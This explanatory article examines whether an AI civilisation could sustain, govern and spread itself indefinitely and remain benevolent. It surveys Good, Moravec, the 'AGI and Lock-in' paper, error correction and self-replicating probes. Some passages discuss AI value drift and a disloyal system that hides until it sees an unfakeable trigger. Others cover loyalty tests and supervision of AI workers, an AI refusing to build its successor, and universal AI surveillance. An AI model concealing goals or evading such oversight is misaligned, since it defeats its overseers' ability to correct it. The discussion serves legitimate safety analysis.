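# Self-sustaining machine civilisations: could an AI society run, govern and expand itself indefinitely and stay benevolent?

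## What the claim is and where it comes from

A self-sustaining machine civilisation is a hypothetical society of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that does all the work of keeping itself going. The strongest claim is that a society of superintelligent machines, meaning ones far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, could maintain, govern and improve itself without people, spread through the galaxy, and stay benevolent to its creators for as long as physics allows. The idea has no standard name. Mathematicians, roboticists and philosophers have argued for parts of it, mostly separately, since the early 1960s.

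### The five parts

To maintain itself, the society has to do everything that now keeps computers running: mine ore, make chips, generate power, and repair the machines that do these jobs. Producing each component is easier than getting all the processes to work together. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares autonomous AI with attempts to construct life, where the processes that produce and maintain the parts must not disable one another. The AI in that comparison still gets its power and computing resources from outside, while a machine civilisation would have to supply its own.

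Governing means that the machines decide among themselves who gets which resources, which projects go ahead and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Improvement means that the machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn. This doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many AI agents, automated tests and data centres, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

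Spreading takes the society beyond Earth. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could last, notes that the expanding Sun will end all life on Earth in a few billion years. The remaining part is benevolence towards the creators, which the other four do not imply, because a society that had exterminated its creators could still repair itself, keep order, invent and spread.

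"Indefinitely" applies to all five parts at once. If the society has a constant risk p each year of permanently failing in at least one part, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)^t. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%, and its chance of surviving ten thousand is about one in 22,000. For even odds of lasting a million years, the combined yearly risk across all five parts can be no more than about seven in ten million. Any constant risk above zero makes eventual failure certain. For the society to have a chance of lasting forever, the yearly risk has to keep falling, fast enough that the sum over all future years is finite.

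The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers this impossible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a failure. The weak premise is that a single bug is enough to cause that failure. Living bodies and telephone networks run for long periods despite constant faults, because they repair them or route around them. His argument is stronger for faults that the society would not recognise as faults, most obviously a gradual change in its own goals.

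The parts of the claim also interfere with one another. Machines that redesign themselves may redesign their goals, and colonies many light years apart are hard to govern. Optimists often make a more modest claim. An essay in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that intelligent machines will cater to people better than people do, and will be motivated to do so "at least for a while".

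### Good's last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good combined several parts of the claim in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected such machines to link up so closely that whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two would presumably decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. He ultimately wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978.

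Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the better-known version. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

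Benevolence depends entirely on that proviso, and Good did not say how to meet it. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, valued the machine at a million times as much, and added that he was not sure whether the figure was positive or negative. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of "surviving indefinitely", or might make humans redundant. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought this no great obstacle, since the machine could improve itself bit by bit instead. But the story's concern also applies to gradual improvement, because the machine that results from many upgrades may not want what the original wanted. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017) builds a fictional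 scenario on this worry. Its engineers accept Good's argument and set the machine to improve itself, but they cut it off from the internet because they cannot tell how its goals will change as it redesigns itself.

The explosion step has a gap too. Good called it unquestionable, but it happens only if machines' ability to design better machines grows at least as fast as the difficulty of further improvements. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and 21 co-authors, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, tried to quantify this condition. According to *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, their central quantity is r, the return to research effort. If r is above 1, progress produces stronger AI researchers quickly enough for progress itself to accelerate. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of roughly 1.2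 to 1.9. If AI systems took over all AI research and r stayed in that range, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

Both conditions are demanding. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists the paper's own reservations, which are that scarce computing hardware, the difficulty of automating the last pieces of research, and diminishing returns could each slow or prevent the intelligence explosion. Even a full explosion would establish only one of the five parts.

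### Moravec's successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec went beyond Good's machine adviser and described an entire society of machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* (excerpted at organism.earth), he predicted that machines would sooner or later handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". He thought culture could then evolve independently of human biology, and he did not regard this as a disaster. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" that would learn human skills and share human goals and values.

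Moravec's essay *The Age of Robots* (1993), which came between the two books, gives the fullest account of how people would fare. He expected robots with human competence by about 2040, followed by companies with no human staff. People would live on taxes from those companies, in what he described as the long and comfortable retirement of the human race. Only humans would have the vote. Engineers would write an elaborate body of law into each company's motives, so that it would not want to cheat. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against rogues, and anti-trust clauses would make overgrown companies split.

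Moravec meant these arrangements for Earth, but he expected the fastest growth to happen in space, where a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could turn local material into a facility of almost any size. Companies there that were cut off from their parent firms would seldom face situations in which their inbuilt laws applied, and the laws would matter less and less as the machines altered themselves without direction from human voters. If an entity failed to keep up with its neighbours, one of them would probably eat it and use its matter and useful thoughts for its own goals. He suggested that the police clauses might grow into a defence system for Earth.

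Moravec still expected the machines beyond Earth to behave decently, for two reasons. Beings that live for ages and remember billions of partners have much to gain from a good reputation. Each would also divide its mind into a detailed design that it changed often and a constitution of general principles that it almost never changed. Neither reason offers retired humans much protection. Reputation matters between parties that need each other's business, and people on what he called "slow Earth" would have little to offer. He also thought the constitutions would themselves evolve by Darwinian selection, through rare alterations that spread if they worked. His civilisation meets four parts of the claim, and meets the fifth only as far as human law can reach. Readers can call that a success if they see the machines as heirs, but not if they want the creators looked after.

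Later writers studied the technical questions separately. Some examined whether self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on arrival, could fill the galaxy. Others examined durability, including Finnveden and colleagues, who argue that AI could let an institution pursue almost any chosen goal, and so even a terrible one, for millions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also links AI to durability in political regimes, because no ruler can be sure that human supporters will stay loyal, whereas permanent loyalty from AI supporters would be much easier to secure. Separating the two questions makes each easier to study, but neither addresses whether a machine civilisation would be benevolent.

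### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It could replace a given surgeon or plumber, for example, without lowering the standard of the work or raising its cost. AGI is enough for most arguments about durability. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early description of it. One example would be a system that solved in an afternoon the problems that the best mathematicians had spent their careers on, and was equally far ahead in law and engineering.

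An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intended. If a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list, an aligned system gets patients treated sooner, while a misaligned one might delete names from the list. An aligned system is not necessarily benevolent, because its designer may have intended cruel goals.

Value drift is a change in a system's goals that the system would not have endorsed beforehand. For example, if a machine assigned to protect a forest had to fund itself for a century by selling timber, selling timber might become one of its goals.

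Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AI systems trained on the moral views of the 1960s, which could have carried that decade's prejudices far into the future. Human extinction is another example. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in by whether anyone is still able to make a change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it gives no clear answer for beings designed to dislike certain changes. They instead define lock-in by probability, as an event that greatly reduces the number of outcomes that have a realistic chance of happening. They acknowledge the drawback that this definition doesn't distinguish a society that rashly makes today's best guess permanent from a thoughtful one that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the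 arguments.

### Standing still and advancing

A society can last by freezing its technology and institutions and spending its effort on repair. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. Machines that meet nothing new have little to learn, so their values have few occasions to shift. At the extreme, the society would halt philosophy as well as technology, so that no argument could unsettle its principles. But it would be helpless against anything its frozen technology could not handle. If it stopped inventing before it learned to cross space, it would not survive the destruction of the Earth.

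The five-part claim needs the other version, a society that lasts while it keeps advancing. Moravec thought only this kind could last, writing in *Mind Children* that a mind aspiring to immortality must be ready to adapt constantly from the inside. This version is much harder to defend, and people debating the claim often switch between the two. Error correction, which means storing or computing data redundantly so that random faults can be found and undone, gives good reason to think that a written description of a goal could survive unchanged for ages. A society that stands still needs little more than that, but an advancing one also has to apply the description to situations its founders never imagined, using minds they did not design.

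The two versions might eventually converge. At what Finnveden and colleagues call technological maturity, a society has invented every major technology, so new inventions can no longer change its values. An advancing civilisation would then have to preserve its values only through a limited period of upheaval, after which its technology could stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues also see merit in an institution that resists every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

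### The main positions

Supporters of durability by design hold that builders who understood alignment well enough could make AI institutions that keep their original values indefinitely. Others argue that competition will decide the outcome, because the variants that copy themselves fastest will come to outnumber the rest, whatever the founders wanted. A third group expects people to lose power even if no machine ever attacks them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes human institutions that weaken until they would have to compete with AI systems for the resources to recover. A fourth group argues that because people make mistakes, no generation should build machines that nobody can later correct or stop.

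## The case that a machine government could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed argument that a machine government could last. They argue that if AGI exists, founders could store a detailed set of values for a very long time without loss, and staff an institution entirely with AI workers that pursue those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep to its purpose for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

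Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but say little about whether it is likely. They think that a society could settle into many different stable forms, and that early choices decide which. They disagree with people who think the far future is already settled, either because competition will push intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest or because moral reflection will bring every civilisation to the same conclusions. They also disagree with people who think that nothing can ever settle it, and that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the next thousand years.

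The government's goal could be, for example, democratic decision-making, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or reverence for a particular religion. The argument concerns only how long the government would last, whatever its goal. AI workers about as capable as people would be enough to sustain the government, provided it could make as many as it needed.

### Why governments have fallen so far

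Finnveden and colleagues argue that past governments fell for reasons that AGI would largely remove, so history is weaker evidence than it seems against a government lasting a million years.

Many governments fell to invaders. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Foreigners can also unsettle a government without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost eliminated guns during its long isolation, but the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave its government a reason to rearm. A world government would have no foreigners to fear unless they came from another star or a breakaway colony.

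Human rulers also age and die. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, but after his death the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of his monuments. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the modern example of North Korea, where the regime has tried hard to preserve its original form but each new leader has differed from the last in personality, health and competence. An AI ruler need not age, and if it needs a deputy or a replacement, it can run a copy of itself that starts with exactly the same values.

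New technology can shift power towards groups whose values suit it. Finnveden and colleagues think this matters only while the contenders are fairly equal. Once one coalition dominates and can make any number of loyal workers, they find it implausible that an invention could lift a powerless faction above it. They do acknowledge a difficulty for a government that wants to keep power, obey its population, and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the population to want a different government, the existing one has to give up one of these aims. A benevolent government would probably hold all three, so this problem is worse for it than for a cruel one.

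The last cause is rebellion. A coup needs soldiers or police who launch it, or who stand aside when they could have stopped it. If loyal AI systems do those jobs, there is nobody to defect. A popular uprising would have to defeat that loyal army, and the population would lack the means to do it.

All this weakens the evidence from history, but Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that it does more than that, or that their list of causes is complete. A machine government could also fail in ways that no human government has. If its officials were a million copies of one mind, they might all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human officials differ enough that a mistake that tempts one may not tempt the next.

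### Storing values in minds

Founders have usually passed on their wishes in writing, which records too little of their thinking. Finnveden and colleagues give the Bible as an example. Its writers have far more influence today than people who lived before writing, but nobody can work out what those writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise.

A stored mind could answer questions about what an institution's founders intended. It could be a whole-brain emulation, a detailed copy of a person's brain run as software. If that proves too hard, an AI system could spend a long time with the founders, learning what they meant and how they would decide difficult cases. Suppose they wanted to preserve democracy, and a thousand years later somebody proposes that each copy of a digital person should get a vote. A written constitution might not cover this. A mind that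 had learned the founders' reasons could see that anyone able to pay for a million copies would win every election. Whenever a case was unclear, the institution could start the mind up from storage, explain the situation and get its ruling.

The three acknowledge that some values don't fit this scheme. A founder might object to locking anything in, or want a decision procedure that can't stay the same for long.

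### Error correction

A stored mind is a very large file, and computer memory decays as cosmic rays flip bits and parts wear out. The basic remedy is to keep several copies and trust whatever most of them agree on. If faults strike the copies independently, the chance that faults corrupt more than half of them falls exponentially with the number of copies.

Keeping whole copies is a wasteful way to protect information from errors. The noisy-channel theorem, a central result of information theory, shows how much better a code can do. Every channel has a capacity, which is the most information it can carry reliably per bit sent. Below that capacity, the chance of error can be made as small as anyone likes if the messages are long enough. If a channel flips each bit with probability p, its capacity is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 1%, the capacity is about 0.92, so in principle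 a message only about 9% longer than the original can get through almost perfectly. Sending every bit three times makes the message 200% longer and still leaves about three errors in every ten thousand bits. The theorem doesn't give a way to construct the codes, but the best ones now come close to the limit.

Errors also compound when a mind carries out a long computation. The simplest remedy is to break the computation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass the most common answer to the next step. If the most common answer from k machines is wrong with probability of about e^(−ck), where c is a constant, then the probability of an error anywhere in w steps is at most about w × e^(−ck). To hold that probability at some small value δ, k has to be about ln(w/δ)/c. The number of machines per step therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a computation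 a thousand times longer means adding a fixed number of machines to each step. The whole computation takes about w log w operations instead of w.

The machines that count the votes can also make mistakes. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this in 1952. He encoded the data redundantly and alternated steps of computation with steps of repair, so that errors did not accumulate. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made his argument rigorous. The method works only if the components are reliable enough. In von Neumann's construction from three-way votes, each component had to fail less than about 0.7% of the time. Later work raised the limit for three-way votes to one in six, for circuits that use each component's output only once. Above that limit, the repair steps cannot correct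 errors fast enough. Modern hardware is so far below these thresholds that most computers don't use such methods.

Even good parts don't make a memory permanent. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes rows and grids of cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours while random faults occur. If the cells form a line and each copies the majority of itself and its two neighbours, the line eventually loses its starting pattern, because majority voting doesn't stop a patch of errors from growing at its edges. Toom found rules that preserve some of the starting pattern for ever, even though any cell can fail at any time, but these rules need an infinite grid. A finite system always loses its memory eventually if faults can turn any state into any other.

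Because a machine civilisation is finite, a fixed amount of redundancy lets it last a very long time but not for ever. If it keeps adding copies, so that their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of its age with a large enough constant, the yearly risk of failure falls fast enough for the total over all future years to stay finite. Random faults alone therefore don't rule out indefinite survival, as long as there is energy to run the extra copies.

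A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would need for the chance of any error in a billion years to fall below 1%. A co-author replied with a rough calculation based on a published error rate for ordinary working memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies of each bit and a majority vote every day, there would still be around a million errors in the petabyte. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. To cover earthquakes and technicians' mistakes, he then added five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and each replaced within a day. The chance that at least one site was always working came to 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites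 takes 25 times the original storage.

According to the same discussion, a civilisation that used 96% of its storage to back up everything would fall behind its rivals. But giving the same protection to a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take little storage.

### Faults that hit every copy

These calculations all assume that the faults are independent. A simpler example shows how much depends on that.

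Suppose a civilisation keeps several copies of its founding values and repairs them once a century by majority vote. Each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any century, independently of the others. If most copies are corrupt at the vote, the repair spreads the wrong version to all of them and the original is lost. With three copies, the probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003 per century, which makes it almost certain to happen within a billion years, or ten million centuries. With eleven copies, at least six would have to be corrupted in the same century. The probability of that is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per century, or about 0.4% over a billion years.

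We can also assume a one-in-a-million chance per century of a fault that corrupts every copy at once, such as a mistake in the repair program they all share.

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in a century | Expected failures in a billion years | Expected failures with the common fault added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2,980 | about 2,990 |
| 5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | about 99 | about 109 |
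| 7 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3.4 | about 13 |
| 11 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.004 | about 10 |

The fault shared by all the copies should occur about ten times in a billion years, and a single occurrence would be enough to cause failure. The chance of avoiding it for that long is about one in 22,000, whether there are eleven copies or a thousand. The impressive figures for error correction therefore depend on the copies failing independently. The petabyte calculation has the same weakness, because it treats failures at the five sites as unrelated.

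Finnveden and colleagues consider this assumption fair for small hardware faults but clearly false for larger events, since no way of arranging data inside a computer can protect it from a meteor. They answer that events big enough to damage many bits at once are rare, usually easy to notice, and almost always local, so copies in distant places can replace what is lost. This answer does not cover worldwide catastrophes or deliberate action. It also does not cover gradual changes that spread unnoticed through every mind in the institution, which they treat separately.

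Formation Research accept the conclusion about storage in *AGI and Lock-in*, but treat it as a warning because the same methods would preserve a tyranny. They add that operating systems already behave consistently when people replace the hardware underneath. This is a poor analogy for a government lasting a million years, since engineers update operating systems all the time. They also write that nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction argument since the paper came out, so it has had little independent testing.

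### Keeping the workers loyal

A perfect record of the founders' values helps only if the workers follow it. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that the problem could be very hard. Human brain emulations would carry over human values in detail, but each copy might put its own happiness first and come into conflict with the others. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect newly designed AI to work better than emulations.

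They think that a lasting institution needs only an easier version of alignment. Its AI workers don't have to be smarter than people. Their values only have to be close to the founders', because one small error may be better than passing values on imperfectly to every new generation of humans. The builders can also use slow and expensive methods, such as years of studying how one system works internally, because a dominant institution could stop anyone else from running unaligned AI.

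The last point looks circular, because the institution would need loyal AI to become dominant but would need to be dominant already to have time to make its AI loyal. A coalition of existing states could avoid this by using human soldiers and officials to hold power while it made its AI loyal. If the coalition let AGI spread before it had finished, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would end up ruling the world, which could also last a very long time.

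AI workers that start out loyal may not stay loyal, because they have to learn about the world to act in it. Learning could change their goals if those goals are mixed in with everything else they know, as human values seem to be. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that this sometimes happens and proposes safeguards to keep a change in one system's goals from spreading to the whole institution.

The easiest safeguard is to reset systems often. A worker that does routine repairs can go back every evening to a version the institution has already tested, so it never builds up enough experience to drift very far. Frequent resets also make testing easier, because the institution needs to check only how a system behaves over a day rather than a century.

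Scientists and judges can't work like that, because they need to remember what they have learned. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind and tell them only what they need to know. The choice of what to tell them could bias the result, so several copies would get the same evidence in different orders and with different summaries, and then discuss the case. If their verdicts depended on which argument they had heard first, the institution would know the process was flawed.

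Less experienced copies can also supervise more experienced ones. In an example from Finnveden and colleagues, the institution needs engineering research. It would find the smallest change that gives a trusted system the necessary skills, and test the result thoroughly. That system could then spend years on a problem, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. They could stop a disastrous design even if they didn't recognise the best one. Several could also vote, much as some armed forces require two people to act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

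A supervisor that knows less than the system it oversees can misjudge that system's decisions, because a good decision can easily be summarised in a way that sounds terrible to someone without the background. Supervisors who object whenever they are shocked will block anything new, but waiting until they are certain will let slow changes get past them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest setting strict standards for a fair summary, or requiring very strong evidence before concluding that the better-informed system has gone wrong.

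Loyalty tests are the last safeguard. The institution could put a system into a realistic simulation of a crisis, perhaps one where it sees a colleague plotting and has to decide whether to report it. If the testers are at least as clever as the system, they should notice any clue that would give the test away. But some situations are much easier to recognise than to fake. For example, nobody can currently find the prime factors of certain enormous numbers, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of such a number, and no tester could produce them for a simulation. The three therefore want extra supervision whenever something unprecedented appears, and tools that let supervisors inspect a system's beliefs and intentions directly.

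These tests work best when the institution never improves its AI, because then no system is ever cleverer than its testers. If the institution wants better AI, Finnveden and colleagues suggest moving up in small steps and using many fast testers to check each slightly stronger system, though they can only hope that this would work. An advancing civilisation would have to repeat that step many times, each time relying on judgements that the previous step had left slightly less secure.

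Fresh copies undo changes made since the founding, but they also bring back every flaw in the original mind, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. The reader imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a weakness in reasoning that all the civilisation's minds share (a common fault, in the terms of the earlier example). Every fresh copy finds it convincing, and the vote is unanimous.

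The reply was that a civilisation could review such arguments under many different conditions and with many different minds. If it was still afraid of them, it could fall back on banning philosophy, though the person who suggested this thought it was a bad idea. A ban would also make it harder for the machines to keep learning what is good for people, because a civilisation that bans moral argument can't discover that it has been treating someone badly.

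### A government without rivals

The institution also has to survive people who want to bring it down. Finnveden and colleagues consider a "dominant institution", one that starts with uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel defined lock-in in 2021 as a singleton run by AGI whose values don't change.

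A human government depends on people who could stop work, such as those who keep the electricity running. In a dominant institution, loyal AI systems would do every essential job, from generating electricity to commanding the army, so nobody could harm it by refusing to cooperate. An opponent would have to take action against the institution, which could watch for that. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person all the time.

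The three consider this affordable. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips rented for about ten dollars an hour and together probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about 88,000 dollars, and watching eight billion people about 700 trillion, or roughly seven times the world's economic output. The plan therefore depends on cheaper computing. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every ten years. Even at the slowest rate, the bill would drop to about 19 trillion dollars a year after two decades, and an economy full of AGI might be much richer by then. The plan also depends on making many more chips, since in 2022 there were only enough for a few million watchers.

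The institution would probably need mainly to stop others from building weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into space to found a rival. It might also want to control some ideas, though Finnveden and colleagues think this would matter much less than in human dictatorships, because the officials would be loyal anyway. They are least sure about hacking. A flaw in software that runs everywhere could cause damage worldwide, and a world with one central government might be more exposed to it than a divided one. An AI system cleverer than its guards would also be hard to watch, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own.

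None of this requires the population to be powerless, since the institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

A dominant institution may never exist. In reply to readers, one of the three agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in. But he or she saw a real chance that the powers would agree on a common institution, or that each would make itself stable because defence had become much easier than attack. Founders would also not have to get everything right at the start. They might first build something that could last a few decades and use that time to make it last for centuries.

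Probability also gives a general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually, just as an institution with a constant yearly risk of failure will almost certainly fail. This argument gives no reason to expect the final state to be a good one.

### Disasters, aliens and the end of usable energy

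Natural disasters are the most obvious threat to every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues use Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in ten thousand chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A machine government as fragile as our civilisation would probably fail within that time, so the argument depends on machines being much tougher than people.

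There are good reasons to think machines would survive most natural disasters. A large asteroid or a supervolcano threatens the whole world mainly because the dust blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy. Natural diseases couldn't infect them. Computer viruses might in principle arise by accident, much as biological ones did, but evolution needs copying errors, and error correction removes nearly all of those. Machines could still come to differ through their experiences, so the institution would have to watch for any bug that seemed to be spreading itself. An asteroid big enough to melt the Earth's surface might destroy them, but even the one that killed the dinosaurs came nowhere near doing that, and the institution would probably learn to deflect such objects.

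The deadline set by the Sun is much further off. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. A civilisation that moved away in time could settle a few solar systems close enough for messages to pass between them within years. More distant colonies could carry the same stored values and rules agreed in advance for resolving differences if they met again.

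Finnveden and colleagues accept several limits that no institution could remove. They take aliens most seriously, because another civilisation might already be stronger when the two first met, and dominance on Earth would then offer no protection. According to current predictions, in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Aliens from other groups could then no longer arrive, but the civilisation's own colonies in different groups would also lose contact permanently, and each would have to keep its values without help from the others.

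Usable energy will also run out. Error correction needs a steady supply, and the second law of thermodynamics means that the supply is finite. Some unknown physical event might end everything sooner. The standard theories don't predict one, but the universe is only about 13 billion years old and scientists have studied it for a few hundred years, which is little experience for forecasting trillions.

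### How confident they are

Finnveden and colleagues call the parts of their argument about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but they are "somewhat less certain" that an institution could align its AI systems and keep them aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could get rid of almost any internal source of drift it wanted to.

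The institution needs all these parts at once, so it cannot be more reliable than its workers' loyalty. Better storage would not help a government whose officials' goals had slowly changed.

The three are most confident that a stagnant civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth. Moving into space and lasting for billions or trillions of years would require more technology and leave more time for aliens or unknown physics to disrupt it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say their arguments support at least a 20% probability that such a society is feasible.

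They call a society stable if a very well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would expect it to last. The 20% is therefore the lowest probability they would give to such a society being possible at all, not the chance that people will build one or that the one they build will survive.

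## The case that self-copying machines could fill the galaxy

To fill the galaxy, a machine civilisation would have to reach about 250 billion stars. Building that many spacecraft at home would be far too expensive, so the usual proposal is to launch a few self-replicating probes, which would land on moons or asteroids and send their copies on to other stars. Fitting an industrial economy into a spacecraft turns out to be harder than flying it to another star.

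### A builder and a description

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, lists the usual reasons many people have thought a machine could not reproduce. One is that each generation of machines should be simpler than its maker, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine working from a description of itself would have to carry that description, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

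Von Neumann got round both objections by dividing the machine into a builder and a tape. The builder can make anything that its instructions describe, if it has the right parts. The tape holds instructions for making a builder. The machine first follows these instructions to make a new builder with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one, symbol by symbol, without acting on what the symbols mean, so the tape never has to describe itself. The last instruction switches the new machine on. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy for the next cell.

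The builder has to be universal, meaning that it can make any machine that consists of a finite number of parts of certain fixed kinds. A builder made of such parts can therefore make a copy of itself. Von Neumann proved that this is possible in an imaginary world, a grid of squares in which each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest version as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long.

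Von Neumann hardly addressed whether each generation of machines could be better than the last, so his proof is of little help in judging whether a society could keep improving itself. He also assumed that the machines would not have to make their own parts. In his mechanical version, the machine floats in a sea of spare components and picks out the ones it needs. The more finished those components are, the less impressive the copying is. The NASA team, for example, imagined a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

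### Closure

Engineers use the word "closure" for the extent to which a factory can supply its own materials, parts and assembly work. A factory with full closure can copy itself from rock and sunlight, but any gap means it needs an outside supplier.

A NASA team proposed a factory on the Moon that would start from a 100-ton "seed", use only local materials and established processes, and grow until it could build duplicates of itself. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could expect to land about that much, roughly the mass of four Apollo lunar modules. The figure therefore reflects what a rocket could carry more than what a self-copying factory would weigh. To reach closure, the point at which the factory could make everything it needed, the team would look for anything it could not make, add equipment to make it, and then check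 what the new equipment needed. The team argued that closure was plausible but did not prove it. Proving it would require listing every distinct part in the factory, down to the screws and washers, with the number of each, and then showing that the factory could make them all.

A factory also needs information. One option was for workers on Earth to control the machines directly, so that the factory copied its hardware while people supplied much of the know-how. AGI would remove this dependence on people, but it wouldn't by itself provide any missing parts.

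Small gaps in what a factory can make for itself matter because the number of factories grows exponentially. Suppose a factory can make 95% of its own mass, so that each 100-ton copy needs five tons of parts from Earth. Ten doublings produce 1,023 copies and require about 5,100 tons of parts, and the eleventh doubling requires as much again. The number of factories can grow only as fast as the shipments do. That might be acceptable on the Moon, but nobody can send parts to a probe at another star within a useful time.

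Microchips are the clearest gap in a probe's ability to copy itself. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small probe, designed around current and near-term technology, that could reproduce an estimated 70% of its mass. It would bring its chips and other microelectronics from home. If each copy needs 30% of a probe's mass in imported parts, a probe carrying its own weight in spares could supply three copies, which would have no spares to make more.

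Ellery (2022), in *Self replicating probes in SETI*, is more optimistic and calls self-replication technology "imminent". His evidence, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), is that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print the circuitry for neural networks. The group thinks probes could make the motors from materials found in every star system. Printed motors are progress, because motors drive nearly everything that moves in a factory. But identifying a way to print circuits is far from building a machine that turns asteroid rock into working computers and copies itself.

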